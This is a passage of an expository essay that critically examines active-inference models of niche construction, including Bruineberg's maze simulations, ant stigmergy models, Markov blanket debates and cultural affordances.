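The starting counts determine how quickly an agent's beliefs change. An agent with counts of 1/8 each starts with a belief of 0.5 that the square is open, and seeing it open once raises that belief to 1.125/1.25 = 0.9. An agent with counts of 2 each also starts at 0.5, but the same observation raises its belief only to 3/5 = 0.6. Large counts therefore act as high precision, which is separate from how likely the agent thinks the square is to be open. In one example from Bruineberg's thesis, the open count is 0.5 and the closed count is 4.5. This agent thinks the square is probably closed, and one open observation raises its belief that the square is open from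 0.1 to 0.25.

The same arithmetic applies to the maze. A square that starts with 1 closed count and no open counts has zero probability of being open, but four visits raise that probability to 4/5 = 0.8. If it starts with 16 closed counts, four visits raise the probability only to 4/20 = 0.2. The simulation uses expected logarithms of the probabilities, but these simpler fractions show why the runs come out as they do.

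### Quick and stubborn agents

Suppose a closed square lies on the direct route to the target, in a yielding maze where it has 1 closed count. A quick learner (prior counts of 1/8 each for open and closed) and a stubborn agent (2 each) step on it and see that it is closed. The quick learner's belief that it is open falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the stubborn agent's falls only to 0.4. The step has raised the actual probability that the square is open from 0 to 0.5. The quick learner goes around the square next time. The stubborn agent steps on it again and has an even chance of finding it open.

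Bruineberg and colleagues ran all four combinations of agent and maze, and compared them at the fourth trial:

| | Yielding maze | Rigid maze |
|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | Learns the existing route, and opens a shortcut that it never uses | Learns the existing route and keeps to it |
| Stubborn agent | Wears a new path towards the target | Fails to learn an open route |

The quick learner in the yielding maze opens the shortcut on its early trials, before it has learned to avoid those squares. It then takes the same route as it would in a rigid maze and never discovers that the shortcut is open. It starts with weak beliefs, but one look at a closed square makes it almost certain that the square is closed, so it doesn't go back to check. Its drive to explore doesn't bring it back either, because it sends the agent towards squares it is unsure about.

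The clearest path appears when the agent learns slowly and the maze changes easily. The agent starts out undecided about whether the squares on its route are open, and it learns so slowly that it opens them before it can conclude that they are closed.

An agent can also give up, as one with counts of 1/2 each did in a maze that hardly changed. It became convinced that the area between it and the target was closed, and stayed on an open square. According to the paper, the stubborn agent would try a route parallel to its first one, learn that this was closed too, and then stop in the same place. From then on, these agents see what they predict, although they never reach the target. This is close to the dark-room problem, except that these agents still prefer to be elsewhere and have only concluded that they can't get there.

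At the extremes of the range that Bruineberg and colleagues describe, enormous counts in the maze would allow only learning, and enormous counts in the agent only niche construction. But an agent whose belief stayed at 0.5 would gain nothing in predictability from its path, because every square, open or closed, would have a surprisal of 0.69 nats. Treading can lower surprisal without learning only if the agent has a fixed belief that the squares are open. If that belief is fixed at 0.9, opening a closed square lowers its surprisal from 2.30 nats to 0.11. For an agent that starts undecided, the path improves predictions, and so raises the evidence for the agent's model, only if the agent also learns that the path is there.

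### Which agent fits best

Bruineberg and colleagues then tracked variational free energy, their measure of fit, for the four pairings over 32 trials. The quick learner in the rigid maze did best. It learned the existing route and then met few surprises.

The quick learner did worse in the maze that changed easily. Its free energy rose sharply in the early trials, because the maze was changing while the agent was still learning it, and then recovered. The slow learner improved slowly and steadily in this maze as it wore its shortcut and learned about it. In the rigid maze, the slow learner's observations remained mildly surprising throughout. Expected free energy followed the same pattern.

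A maze that could change helped the stubborn agent and hurt the quick one, and the best overall score came from a pairing in which the agent hardly altered the maze. The paper aims to show how niche construction "can improve" fit. Its results support that claim, but not the stronger one that reshaping its world generally improves an agent's fit.

The stubborn agent may have done badly in the rigid maze because it was left with a half-made path, which is harder to predict than either no path or a finished one. If it treads on a square once in each of the 32 trials, a square that began with 16 closed counts is then open with probability 32/48, or two in three. The entropy is 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. In the yielding maze, the same square would be open 97% of the time, with an entropy of 0.14 nats.

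Free energy is also a limited measure of fit here, because it depends only on the squares that the agent visits. The quick learner wrongly believes that its shortcut is closed, but this doesn't raise its free energy because it never goes there. A real animal would use energy on every extra step of the longer route, but the simulated agent doesn't get tired or hungry.

Bruineberg and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which they stop both the learning and the changes to the maze and score four agents in each of four mazes. This would show whether a worn maze suits the agent that wore it better than it suits other agents. But the results they then discuss come from agents that were still learning in mazes that were still changing.

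They also plotted the changes in the agent's beliefs and the maze in a shared space, using the two directions that account for 98% of the variation. A quick-learning agent and an easily changed maze moved a long way and came to move in the same direction. They found no common direction with a stubborn agent, even though it made the clearest path. The two lines end at the same point in every plot because each shows the distance from its own final value, so their meeting is not evidence of convergence.

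The exact settings are uncertain. The main text gives the starting counts as either 1/8 or 1,024, but the figure captions give 1/8 and 2 for the agents and 1 and 16 for the mazes, and the discussion of the 32 trials gives the stubborn agent 4. The choice matters because with 1,024 closed counts, a square would still be closed 97% of the time after 32 visits, so a rigid maze would be nearly fixed. Bruineberg notes in a footnote to the thesis that even the supposedly unchanging maze had counts of 4 and changed slightly. The reports of the stubborn agent in the rigid maze also conflict. One caption describes a clear desire path, while the summary says that the agent fails to learn an open path. Both could be true if the agent opened squares without learning that they were open. The overall pattern is therefore safer to rely on than any particular value.

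### What if treading did harm?

The maze's rule only adds to the open count, which is reasonable for long grass. On wet ground, though, each crossing makes more mud and leaves the route harder to use. One could model mud by changing the maze's (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the 2018 simulations don't include that case.

Suppose a square starts with one open count and no closed ones. On the first visit, both agents find it open. The quick learner's belief that it is open rises to 0.9 and the stubborn agent's to 0.6, but the visit has cut the actual probability from 1 to 0.5, so the quick learner's belief is now less accurate than the stubborn agent's. Both agents have learned that this is a good route, so they are likely to return and damage it further. After four visits, the square is open only one time in five. An agent that learned this would probably move to another route and start to damage that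 one.

Eventually, the agent might predict quite accurately what it will see in the maze it has ruined. It would expect closed squares and find them, so the surprisal of what it saw would fall, even though it still preferred open ones.

In both versions, the agent has the same preferences, updates its beliefs by the same rule and scores its moves in the same way. Only the rule for the maze differs, and the modellers wrote it. So the simulation shows that agents minimising free energy can make useful paths in a world where walking makes paths. It does not show that minimising free energy tends to make an organism's marks useful to it, as Constant and colleagues claim for the long run. To support that claim, a model would have to explain why the organism lives in a world that responds to it helpfully, perhaps because selection has removed organisms whose marks did harm.

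Whether a mark helps also depends on how agents respond to it. *PILOC* (2025) describes a method for teams of agents searching for moving targets in unknown places. As in the maze, the program adds 1 to a square when an agent is on it, but here the number represents pheromone, a scent that many insects use as a signal. PILOC steers agents towards the squares with the least pheromone, so that the team spreads out. The pheromone fades and can't rise above a set limit.

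A square that the agent has opened stays open even if the agent never returns, although real grass would grow back. The agent doesn't forget either. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) points out that this kind of counting makes beliefs more and more entrenched unless the modeller adds forgetting. Even a quick learner therefore learns quickly only at the start. If it has found a square open 20 times and the square then closes for good, it needs 20 closed observations to bring its estimated probability that the square is open back to 0.5.

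The agent also doesn't know that it changes the maze. Its model has nothing like the tenant's prediction about thick glass, so it can't take a future path into account when it scores a move. Bruineberg and colleagues say that they could have given the agent this knowledge, and that it would then have planned the best route and carved it out. They left it out to see whether paths would emerge without a plan. The simulation therefore shows construction as a side effect rather than a choice. An agent that knew about its effects would have a reason to recheck a square it had once found closed and to stay off muddy ground.

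The agent's underlying preferences for the target and for open squares also stay fixed. The paper notes that an animal's preferences also change on evolutionary and developmental timescales. If the agents learned their preferences, as in Sajid and colleagues' simulations, those that gave up might come to prefer the square where they stopped.

### Ants that follow one another's trails

The maze has one agent, which makes a path for itself, whereas *Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) simulates an ant colony in which the ants make paths for one another. This is called stigmergy, in which agents leave traces in their surroundings that direct what other agents do.

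The ants walk in a T-shaped area on a 40 × 40 grid, with the nest at the foot of the T and food in one of its arms. Each ant senses the pheromone on its own square and the eight around it, on a scale from 1 to 10, then stays where it is or moves to one of the eight. It looks one step ahead, has no map or memory, and prefers stronger pheromone. It lays a trail only while walking home after finding food.

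Friedman and colleagues ran colonies of 10, 30, 50 and 70 ants for 2,000 steps and moved the food to the other arm every 500 steps. Colonies of every size found the food. The pheromone built up on one arm and then gradually on the other. This switch didn't occur when the modellers removed the ants' preference for stronger pheromone, which left them moving at random.

These ants have no preference for food. Finding it only makes an ant turn for home and start laying a trail. By following and strengthening trails, the ants together produce the observations they prefer, and the nest gets fed as a result. This fits the idea of self-evidencing better than the maze does, because the ants prefer what they deposit.

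However, the ants don't choose whether to deposit pheromone. Expected free energy selects only their movements, while the modellers supplied the rule "add pheromone only when successful and returning home". If ants left pheromone wherever they went, they would find plenty of the pheromone they prefer, but the strongest trails wouldn't necessarily lead to food. The deposit rule makes the ants' marks useful, as (1, 0) does for the agent's marks in the maze.

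The pheromone can fade, but the stated chance is only 0.01% at each step. Taken literally, this gives a square about a 5% chance of losing any pheromone in the 500 steps before the food moves, so fading can explain little of the colony's switch to the other arm. The ants choose their moves at random, with better-scoring moves more likely, so a few will wander off the old trail and find the new food. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025), which models swarms of worms, also finds that persistent trails can be a problem, because they may stop the swarm from exploring new options unless the pheromone evaporates quickly enough.

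The study also reported the ants' distance apart as about 100 for the smallest colony and 900 for the largest. These can't be average distances between two ants, because no two squares on the grid are more than about 55 apart. Dividing by the number of ants gives about 10 and 13, so the larger colony was only slightly more spread out. Friedman and colleagues showed representative runs and did not vary the settings systematically. They present the model as a tool for studying ants and do not claim that it describes what happens inside them.

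### Later simulations

Trails can also form without active inference. In *Emergence of Stigmergic Transport in Granular Environments* (2026), agents pushing through granular material create a network of trails that then guides their movement. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026) shows that agents following local rules about traces can find the best overall routes without computing any global quantity. In *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026), agents form canals without a map of the intended network. A worn path is therefore weak evidence that whatever made it was minimising free energy. In the maze, active inference adds a single measure for comparing agents and worlds of different kinds, and by that measure reshaping the world did not always help.

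A better test would compare agents whose marks last with agents that make the same effort but leave no mark. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) did this in a simulation of evolving agents that release a chemical into their surroundings. In the control runs, the agents used the same energy, but the program didn't add the chemical to the environment. Each condition ran ten times for 50,000 generations. The chemical built up only in the real runs, but complexity did not grow in either condition, and the agents' behaviour was equally complex in both. The study concludes that niche construction was not enough to raise complexity in a system with a fixed genetic alphabet. It measured complexity rather than how well the agents fitted their surroundings, but the same control would be useful for the maze. The rigid maze comes close to this control only if its starting counts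 are very large.

*Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (Nomura and Horii, 2026) goes further than the maze study in one respect, in that expected free energy determines what the agents make. Fourteen agents form two groups of seven, with a few links between the groups. At each of 5,000 steps, every agent creates six artefacts, which are points in a two-dimensional space, and its neighbours may keep them in memory. Agents also compare their interpretations of the artefacts, and learning draws each agent's interpretations towards those of its neighbours. Creating does the opposite, because the formula for expected free energy favours artefacts that the shared interpretations don't yet cover, provided that the agent's own model can still account for them.

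Each group first developed a distinctive set of artefacts, and later individual agents moved into new territory. Nomura and Horii compared these runs with runs in which the agents created nothing, using five random starts for each condition. The similarity between the structure of the artefacts and that of the agents' interpretations stayed at about 0.65 or above when the agents created artefacts, but fell steadily after step 500 when they did not.

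That comparison shows that changing what others observe can keep a group's interpretations in line with its surroundings. But in the runs without creation, the agents also couldn't keep one another's artefacts, so the difference can't be attributed to creation alone. The comparison also measures similarity, not free energy, and the agents create in search of novelty and have no preferred outcome like the maze agent's target. Nomura and Horii acknowledge that their agents have no body or physical environment. The agents produce observations directly, so they never have to wear open anything like a closed square.

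## Whether an environment learns about its inhabitants

The maze modellers described their maze as learning about the agent. Constant and colleagues extended this claim to organisms and their niches in general, arguing that each models the other and that "both niche and phenotype are self-evidencing". If they are right, we should expect animals to fit the places they have altered, because two systems that keep adjusting to each other will come to predict each other.

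The claim rests on the Markov blanket, a way of drawing a line between an organism and everything else.

### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for reasoning with networks of uncertain variables. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest of the network irrelevant to predicting it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and movement sets off the alarm, as a power surge sometimes does. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. If you know whether the alarm is ringing and how bad John's tinnitus is, news of a burglar doesn't help you predict whether he will phone, so the alarm and the tinnitus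 are the blanket of his call.

Friston applied the idea to living things by sorting the states of an organism and its surroundings into internal states (such as those of the brain), external states, and the sensory and active states that form the blanket between them. The surroundings affect the brain only through the senses, and the brain affects the surroundings only through action. The free energy principle then lets a theorist describe the internal states as inferring the external ones.

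Constant and colleagues exchange the labels. An organism's actions are what reach the environment, so they can count as the environment's sensory states. What the organism senses is what the environment does to it, so its sensations can count as the environment's active states. For a beaver and a river, the exchange looks like this:

| | Role from the beaver's side | Role from the river's side |
|---|---|---|
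| The beaver's brain | internal | external |
| Gnawing and dragging wood | active | sensory |
| The sound of water at the beaver's ears | sensory | active |
| The river and the dam | external | internal |

Swapping the organism and the niche leaves the pattern of influences between them unchanged. Constant and colleagues take this to mean that the niche satisfies the same conditions as the organism, and that the two "must be inferring each other". But the symmetry can equally support the opposite conclusion. If having a Markov blanket is enough to infer something, then rivers infer beavers, and anyone who finds that absurd can conclude that a blanket is not enough.

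### Synchrony

Constant and colleagues argue that if an organism and its niche both reduce free energy, their exchange should settle into generalised synchrony. Two coupled systems are in generalised synchrony when a fixed rule relates the state of one to the state of the other, even if the two look nothing alike. In the special case of identical synchrony, the states are equal. Constant and colleagues give the example of two pendulums hanging from one beam, which come to swing together.

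They state as a lemma that if the internal and external states show generalised synchrony, the free energies of the organism and the niche are jointly at a minimum. Their three-step proof assumes identical synchrony.

1. If the two sides have equal states and influence each other in the same way, they move down the same free-energy gradients, so the organism's model of the niche is the same as the niche's model of the organism.
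2. Each side's actions then agree with the model they share, so the beliefs on each side are true.
3. A true belief has no divergence from the ideal reasoner's conclusion, so that term of the free energy vanishes on both sides, and only the surprisal remains.

Constant and colleagues call the proof heuristic. It covers only identical synchrony, and for the general case they say, again heuristically, that the argument must be generalised. The gap matters because no real niche is a copy of its occupant. For example, a burrow has no state that equals a rabbit's hunger. Identical synchrony also requires the organism's sensations and actions to be perfectly correlated, which might be true of a bird hearing its own song but is not true of a worm eating soil.

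The lemma also covers only the case where an organism and its niche synchronise, and does not show that they usually do. Constant and colleagues base that claim on the free energy principle, which they apply to the niche by assuming that it is ergodic, meaning roughly that it keeps returning to the same range of states. But niche construction makes lasting changes to the environment. A valley that a dam has just flooded is not returning to its usual states, and a pond that silts up over the following decades may never settle into any.

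### Two songbirds

Constant and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a simulation of two songbirds from earlier work on communication. Both birds have the same generative model of song but begin with different expectations. Each sings for two seconds and then listens for a reply. The model is chaotic, so small initial differences grow, and the songs diverge when the birds are too far apart to hear each other. When they can hear each other, each bird's song corrects the other's expectations, and the song continues from one turn to the next without a break. A plot of one bird's expectations against the other's then falls along a diagonal line, which indicates identical synchrony.

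In another run the birds also learn. They start with different beliefs about a parameter that shapes the song, and one bird's belief is more precise. The less certain bird learns from the more certain one, just as the nurse's estimate moved most of the way to the good thermometer's reading. Constant and colleagues suggest that either bird can represent the environment. An environment with precise beliefs would then behave like the rigid maze, and one with imprecise beliefs like the yielding maze.

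The modellers gave each bird a generative model, beliefs with a precision, and a rule for reducing free energy. To replace one bird with a river bank, somebody would have to decide what the bank's model was, and the bird simulation doesn't show how to do that. Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the niche in their simulation is another agent. The result is therefore relevant to animals whose surroundings consist largely of one another, such as a flock or a colony. For soil, it illustrates the lemma but doesn't test it. Songs also fade, so if building a niche requires a lasting change that others encounter, the birds build only memories in each other.

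From the simulation, Constant and colleagues draw a measure of how well organisms and niches suit each other, which is the sum of their free energies. They write that it can be compared between pairs of agents, groups or species in any context, but this is doubtful because free energy depends on how finely the model divides up its observations. For example, if a body reads close to 37 °C with a probability of 0.9, that reading has a surprisal of 0.105 nats. If a better thermometer splits the same range into ten equally likely readings, each has a probability of 0.09 and a surprisal of 2.408 nats, though the patient's health hasn't changed. A lower sum shows a better fit only when researchers apply the same model to the same kind of observations, as when they follow one colony through time.

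### Affordances as evidence

*Extended active inference* gives the niche's side of the exchange its own equation. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for a possibility of action that the surroundings offer an animal, as a branch offers a bird somewhere to perch. Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Extended active inference*, write a for an organism's action, μ for its internal states and η for the states of the niche. The niche's free energy is

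F(a, η) = D_KL[ q_η(μ) || p(μ|a) ] − ln p(a)

This is the formula from the burrow example with the roles exchanged. The physical layout of the niche is supposed to encode q_η(μ), a probability distribution over what is going on inside the organism. p(μ|a) is what an ideal reasoner would conclude about the organism after seeing the action. The last term is the surprisal of the action. Its negative, ln p(a), is the log evidence that the action gives for the niche's model, which Constant, Clark and their co-authors identify with the affordance.

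Suppose a trail forks, and nine of the last ten walkers took the left branch. If the wear on the ground represents a model that assigns probabilities of 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right, going left has an affordance of −0.105 and going right has one of −2.303, so the left branch affords more. If the next walker goes right, the count becomes nine to two, the probability of going right rises to 0.18, and its affordance rises to −1.705. Each walker makes the same choice slightly more probable in the model encoded in the ground, and a newcomer who follows the deeper track is likely to arrive where earlier walkers wanted to go.

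That last step depends on the earlier walkers having chosen well. On wet ground, where each crossing makes more mud, the left branch would keep gaining affordance while becoming harder to walk on. A model built from wear alone would also give crossing a new footbridge a probability of zero, because nobody has crossed it yet, even though it offers a way over the stream. Constant and colleagues intend the niche's model to average over the organisms' priors and preferences, so a modeller could give the bridge a high probability from the start. But the modeller would then be supplying the preferences, because the unused planks carry traces only of the preferences of the people who laid them.

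### Recording and inferring

The main objection is that a path records without inferring. Suppose a tracker sees a strip of worn grass leading from a park gate towards a café and infers that people walk that way for coffee. She then hears that a fair was held on the grass last weekend and that the queue for one of its rides stood along the strip. She now thinks the café is less likely to explain the wear, but the grass has not changed. Its wear depends on how often and how heavily feet press on it, whereas her conclusion also depends on what else she knows about the people who were there.

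In the equation, the difference lies in q_η(μ). There is a fact about which explanation the tracker favours, and she will act on that explanation. For the grass, a theorist chooses a rule that translates depths of wear into probabilities about pedestrians, and a different rule would fit the same grass equally well. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is that a good regulator of a system must be a model of it, and Constant and colleagues also extend this theorem to the niche. A beaver regulates the depth of its pond, but nothing suggests that the pond holds any feature of the beaver at a target value.

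*Extended active inference* describes the symmetry between brain and niche as "merely an assumption" that makes it possible to write the model. It uses the symmetry as an analogue, without claiming that niches and brains deserve the same interpretation. This is reasonable, and many sciences make progress with analogues, but it gives up an explanation. If the niche really did reduce its own free energy, that would be a reason to expect it to fit its inhabitants. If it only appears to do so when the fit is good, the good fit still has to be explained.

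### Where to draw the blanket

Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri object to an earlier step in the argument, the use of the Markov blanket itself. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They accuse much of the literature of conflating the two, for instance in claiming that a system stops existing if its Markov blanket breaks down.

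Their main case is Friston's 2013 paper "Life as we know it", in which simulated particles drift in a fluid and affect one another over short distances. Friston stopped one-third of the particles from exerting electrochemical force on the others. He then drew a network of which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and found their blanket by Pearl's rule. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and his co-authors reply that the network included the electrochemical forces but left out the Newtonian ones, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a different network. It is also unsurprising that the blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, since the forces act only at short range.

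The step from "no direct influence" to "blanket" needs extra assumptions too. Bruineberg and his co-authors cite a 2021 paper by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai that explains further assumptions, and note that Friston and others left such assumptions out in 2013 but included some in later papers. An invented example shows why extra assumptions are needed. A track is equally likely to be firm or boggy, and it never changes. Each day a walker's foot gives her a reading that is right four times in five, and her memory holds yesterday's reading. The ground affects her memory only through her foot, as Friston's scheme requires. If today's reading is "firm", the probability that the ground is firm is 0.8. That probability rises to 0.94 if her memory also holds "firm" and falls to 0.5 if it holds "boggy". Her memory therefore contains information about the ground that today's reading does not, so today's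 reading is not a blanket in Pearl's sense, though her whole history of readings would be.

Niche construction makes this difficulty hard to avoid. A worn path and the memory of the person who walked it both keep traces of earlier actions, so the two can be related in ways that current sensations and actions don't account for.

Friston (2022) replied in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, which discusses whether Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are different things, whether theorists use Markov blankets in an ontological sense, and whether there is a privileged Markov blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) take a middle position in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They welcome the distinction between a tool and a real boundary but think a sharp division hides a continuum between the two.

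Whether there is a privileged blanket matters most for niche construction. If the blanket lies at the beaver's skin, the dam is part of the environment, and the beaver constructs a niche. If the "thing" is the colony together with its dam and lodge, then building the dam is growth, much as a snail grows its shell, and the niche begins at the edge of the pond. The equations are compatible with either choice. Thomas Parr, who worked on the maze simulation, discusses the different perspectives we might take while "choosing" a blanket in his commentary *Choosing a Markov blanket* (2020), and connects them with the role of precision and salience in what passes between inside and outside. In *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics* (2023), Friston, Friedman and colleagues consider a cell whose internal temperature seems to follow the outside temperature directly. They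 say that the modeller must either add an intermediate variable, such as the temperature within the membrane, or reclassify the internal temperature as a sensory state.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) concludes that the blanket depends on the observer. It argues that loose definitions obscure the difference between observing and intervening, and that a thinking creature needs a causal picture of its own boundary to work out what its actions do. The maze agent lacked such a picture, so it never discovered that it had opened a shortcut. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, add that neither sort of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the skull.

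Bruineberg and his co-authors distinguish inference with a model from inference within a model. A scientist may do inference with a model by using Markov blankets to predict how a beaver and a river will behave together. The claim that the beaver or the river itself does inference within a model needs philosophical premises beyond the mathematics. There is independent reason to accept those premises for the beaver, whose brain changes with what it senses and controls what it does next. Since there is no such reason for the river, the claim that the two learn about each other is best read as a way of describing the river.

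### Stones, shells and oil

Organisms can pass on information through a place without the place inferring anything. The bearded capuchin monkeys of Boa Vista in Brazil are an example. They crack palm nuts by setting them on a stone or log anvil and hitting them with a hammer stone. This is hard to learn because the monkey has to place the nut so that it stays still, then strike fast enough to break it without knocking it away. Young monkeys spend a great deal of time watching adults and practising with smaller stones and pieces of nut.

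The adults leave their hammer stones behind, along with bits of shell and an oily residue on the anvils. Constant and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Dorothy Fragaszy for the finding that these remains attract the young to the site and that some last for years, even in bad weather. In their account, the young cannot learn just by watching adults. They also need the remains, which keep them practising as they develop.

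This is ecological inheritance, and Constant and colleagues divide what each generation receives into material and energy, such as the stones, and information about how to use them. They measure the information by how much uncertainty it removes, a quantity they call salience. Suppose a young monkey finds eight stones, only one of which makes a good hammer. With no clue, its uncertainty is 2.08 nats. If one stone is oily, and the oily stone is the good one nine times in ten, the monkey's uncertainty falls to 0.52 nats. The oil provides 1.56 nats of information that the monkey would otherwise have had to get by trying out the stones.

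Only the monkey makes inferences in this case. The oil is a useful clue because the adults used the best stone, but it would still mark that stone after the stone had cracked. Constant and colleagues speculate that too much salience can make an environment maladaptive, because organism and niche need to keep some ability to learn from each other. An old, well-oiled anvil in a grove that no longer bears nuts would be a simple example.

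A direct comparison would strengthen the case. Researchers could clean the oil and shells from some anvils, leave others as they were, and record where the young practise and how soon they succeed. If the young went to the clean anvils just as readily, they would probably be following the adults, and the remains would matter less than this account suggests.

The environment that earthworms inherit may have changed the course of their evolution. Their freshwater ancestors had kidneys that get rid of excess water, and a land animal would be expected to evolve kidneys that save it, but earthworms have kept roughly the old kind. *Extended active inference* adopts earlier biologists' explanation that the worms made the soil moist enough to relax the pressure for new kidneys. It also speculates that the burrows lead worms to the wetness their model prefers, so a worm need not work out for itself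 which way to go. The original explanation doesn't need this addition, because moist soil would relax selection on the kidneys whether the worms reached it by minimising free energy or by some simpler response to dryness.

### An evolutionary process or an effect

Biologists agree that earthworms and beavers alter the conditions under which they evolve, but dispute whether niche construction should count as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection or only as something that selection produces and responds to.

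Constant and colleagues take the sceptics' case mainly from the 2014 paper by Scott-Phillips, Laland and others. The sceptics argue that natural selection makes organisms look designed because it keeps traits that raise fitness and removes those that lower it. Niche construction, they say, has no consistent direction, because an altered environment can raise or lower reproductive success, so it gives no basis for predicting adaptation. They accept that it has effects, but put these in the same class as the effects of a tsunami. Its advocates hold that organisms bias selection in non-random ways, and that a developing organism is both a product and a cause of evolution. The disagreement is partly about words. Niche construction may count as an "evolutionary process" if the term covers anything that regularly steers the sorting of inherited variants, but not if it covers only what does the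 sorting itself.

Richard Dawkins, whose 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype* treats a dam as an effect of the beaver's genes, makes a narrower objection. According to Constant and colleagues, he accepts that a good dam may help a beaver's own young and so preserve the genes behind dam-building. He counts the dam's effects on other species as by-products because they don't feed back on those genes, and he thinks most effects of organisms on their surroundings are too loose and vague to count as true niche construction.

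The variational reply is that the marks organisms leave are not random, because the organisms' expectations guide the actions that make them. Constant and colleagues therefore predict that niche construction will bias selection in directions that depend on the organism, and that the fit between organism and niche will grow closer over time. They also predict that features of the niche will become more stable across generations, because a site that attracts use gains marks that attract more use.

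The reply is weakest in its step from "not random" to "helpful". An expectation guides the effects that an animal senses while it acts. A grazing animal that expects a full stomach goes where the grass is, eats it, and gets the observation it expected, but that expectation does not protect next year's grass. If the herd stays, it predictably reduces its own food, so an effect can follow from expectations and still do steady harm.

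Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their account has so far dealt only with positive feedback and that future work should include negative feedback. *Extended active inference* goes further and excludes harmful products such as faeces, as well as cascading effects on other species, from its definition of the cognitive niche. That definition nearly guarantees that constructed niches suit their constructors, so finding that they do would be no evidence for the theory.

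A testable version has to include harmful changes as well, and it has to yield a prediction that Dawkins's view does not. On both views, we should expect beavers to benefit from dams, since selection would have removed beavers whose dams harmed them. The views differ on by-products. Dawkins's view gives no reason to expect that an effect selection has never shaped will help the animal that causes it. If Constant and colleagues are right that by-products also contribute to the fit, such effects should help their producers more often than expected by chance, or at least more often than changes due to weather or geology do. Researchers could test this by measuring the producers' survival and reproduction with and without each change. They would have to choose the by-products before knowing whether they help, because species that ruined their surroundings may have died out and helpful effects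 are easier to notice.

Another test would move colonies between sites. If colonies gradually fit their niches to themselves, a colony should do better in its own old site than an equally healthy colony of the same species that moves in from a similar site. The maze modellers described a similar comparison of four agents in four mazes. A home advantage could come from familiarity alone, so researchers would also need colonies that knew a site well but had altered it little.

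### Selection as a comparison of models

The 2023 synthesis by Friston, Friedman, Constant, Knight, Parr and Campbell extends the variational account from behaviour to evolution. In this account, the genotype encodes a generative model that the organism uses to infer and act on its surroundings. Each lifetime tests whether this kind of organism can persist in this kind of place. A bacterium from a hot spring fails in a cool pond because its genotype encodes the wrong prediction about temperature. Natural selection amounts to Bayesian model selection, a statistical procedure that favours models in proportion to the evidence for them.

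Natural selection can change the shares of genotypes in a population just as Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of models. Suppose that two genotypes are equally common and that the evidence for their models is 0.6 and 0.3. Bayes' rule multiplies each share by the evidence and rescales, which gives two-thirds and one-third. If the first genotype leaves six offspring for every three that the second leaves, the next generation has the same shares. But the match holds only if the number of offspring is proportional to the evidence. An animal made sterile by a changed environment, the case that Klein raised, might go on living a well-predicted life and leave no offspring. Friston and colleagues connect evidence to fitness by formulating adaptive fitness as a quantity that accumulates along an organism's path through life. The connection is therefore part of their formulation and needs separate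 support.

The paper covers only the mathematics and leaves simulations, and comparison with established theories of evolution, to later work. One of its results is that a population of a single kind cannot be modelled alone, so the model has to include populations of different kinds that influence one another. Niche construction would enter through that influence. It complicates the comparison with statistics because a statistician compares models on the same data, whereas animals that change the soil change the data for every organism there.

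Suppose all the animals in a field expect moist soil, half of them dig, and digging keeps the whole field moist. The evidence for the diggers' model and the non-diggers' model is then equally high. If digging reduces an animal's offspring by a tenth, the diggers' share drops from 50% to 47% in one generation, and after 21 generations fewer than one animal in ten digs. The soil then begins to dry out, and the surviving animals, nearly all non-diggers, face dry ground, which was improbable under their model. Digging can last if the moist soil stays close to the diggers and their young, as a dam stays with the family that built it, a condition Dawkins insisted on.

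## How cultures build shared expectations into their surroundings

People constantly infer things about one another, so when a person's surroundings consist largely of other people, the agent and the environment can literally learn about each other. There is no sign that a river infers anything about beavers. Someone who joins an office, however, studies how her colleagues behave while they study her, and both sides adjust. The simulated songbirds also learned about each other.

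Researchers at McGill University in Montreal, later working with Friston, have used this idea to explain how people acquire a culture. *Cultural Affordances* (Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer, 2016) starts from the observation that by the age of four, children hold biases about ethnic groups that match those of the dominant culture, although their parents and teachers mostly don't teach these biases and often don't know that they hold them. Children from minority groups typically prefer the dominant group to their own. By five, children in all cultures have picked up most of what the people around them expect. Explicit teaching can't account for all of this, so children must also learn these expectations in some other way.

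### Affordances that depend on other people

Ramstead and colleagues define an affordance as a relation between a feature of the surroundings and an ability that is part of a group's way of life. For example, a bicycle affords riding only where people learn to ride.

Cultural affordances are the affordances that people meet in human surroundings, and they can be natural or conventional. A natural affordance depends on a reliable correlation. For example, an unpaved road affords a trek to a creature with legs that can manage it. A conventional affordance also depends on what people expect of one another. A red traffic light affords stopping because drivers share a rule about it. The distinction comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who separated the way smoke means fire from the way a word means something. If everybody lost their memory, smoke would still go with fire, but a red light would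 no longer afford stopping.

People can change what a place allows by rebuilding it or by learning something new. A town that wants pedestrians to cross a road safely can build a footbridge, or it can paint a striped crossing and teach drivers to stop there, since the paint does little by itself. To a visitor, the drivers' habit is part of the generative process, as a bridge would be. It also meets the criterion the soundproofed room met, because it affects what other people encounter and outlasts the lessons that produced it. But the habit lasts only while enough drivers keep it up, whereas a bridge can stand unused for decades.

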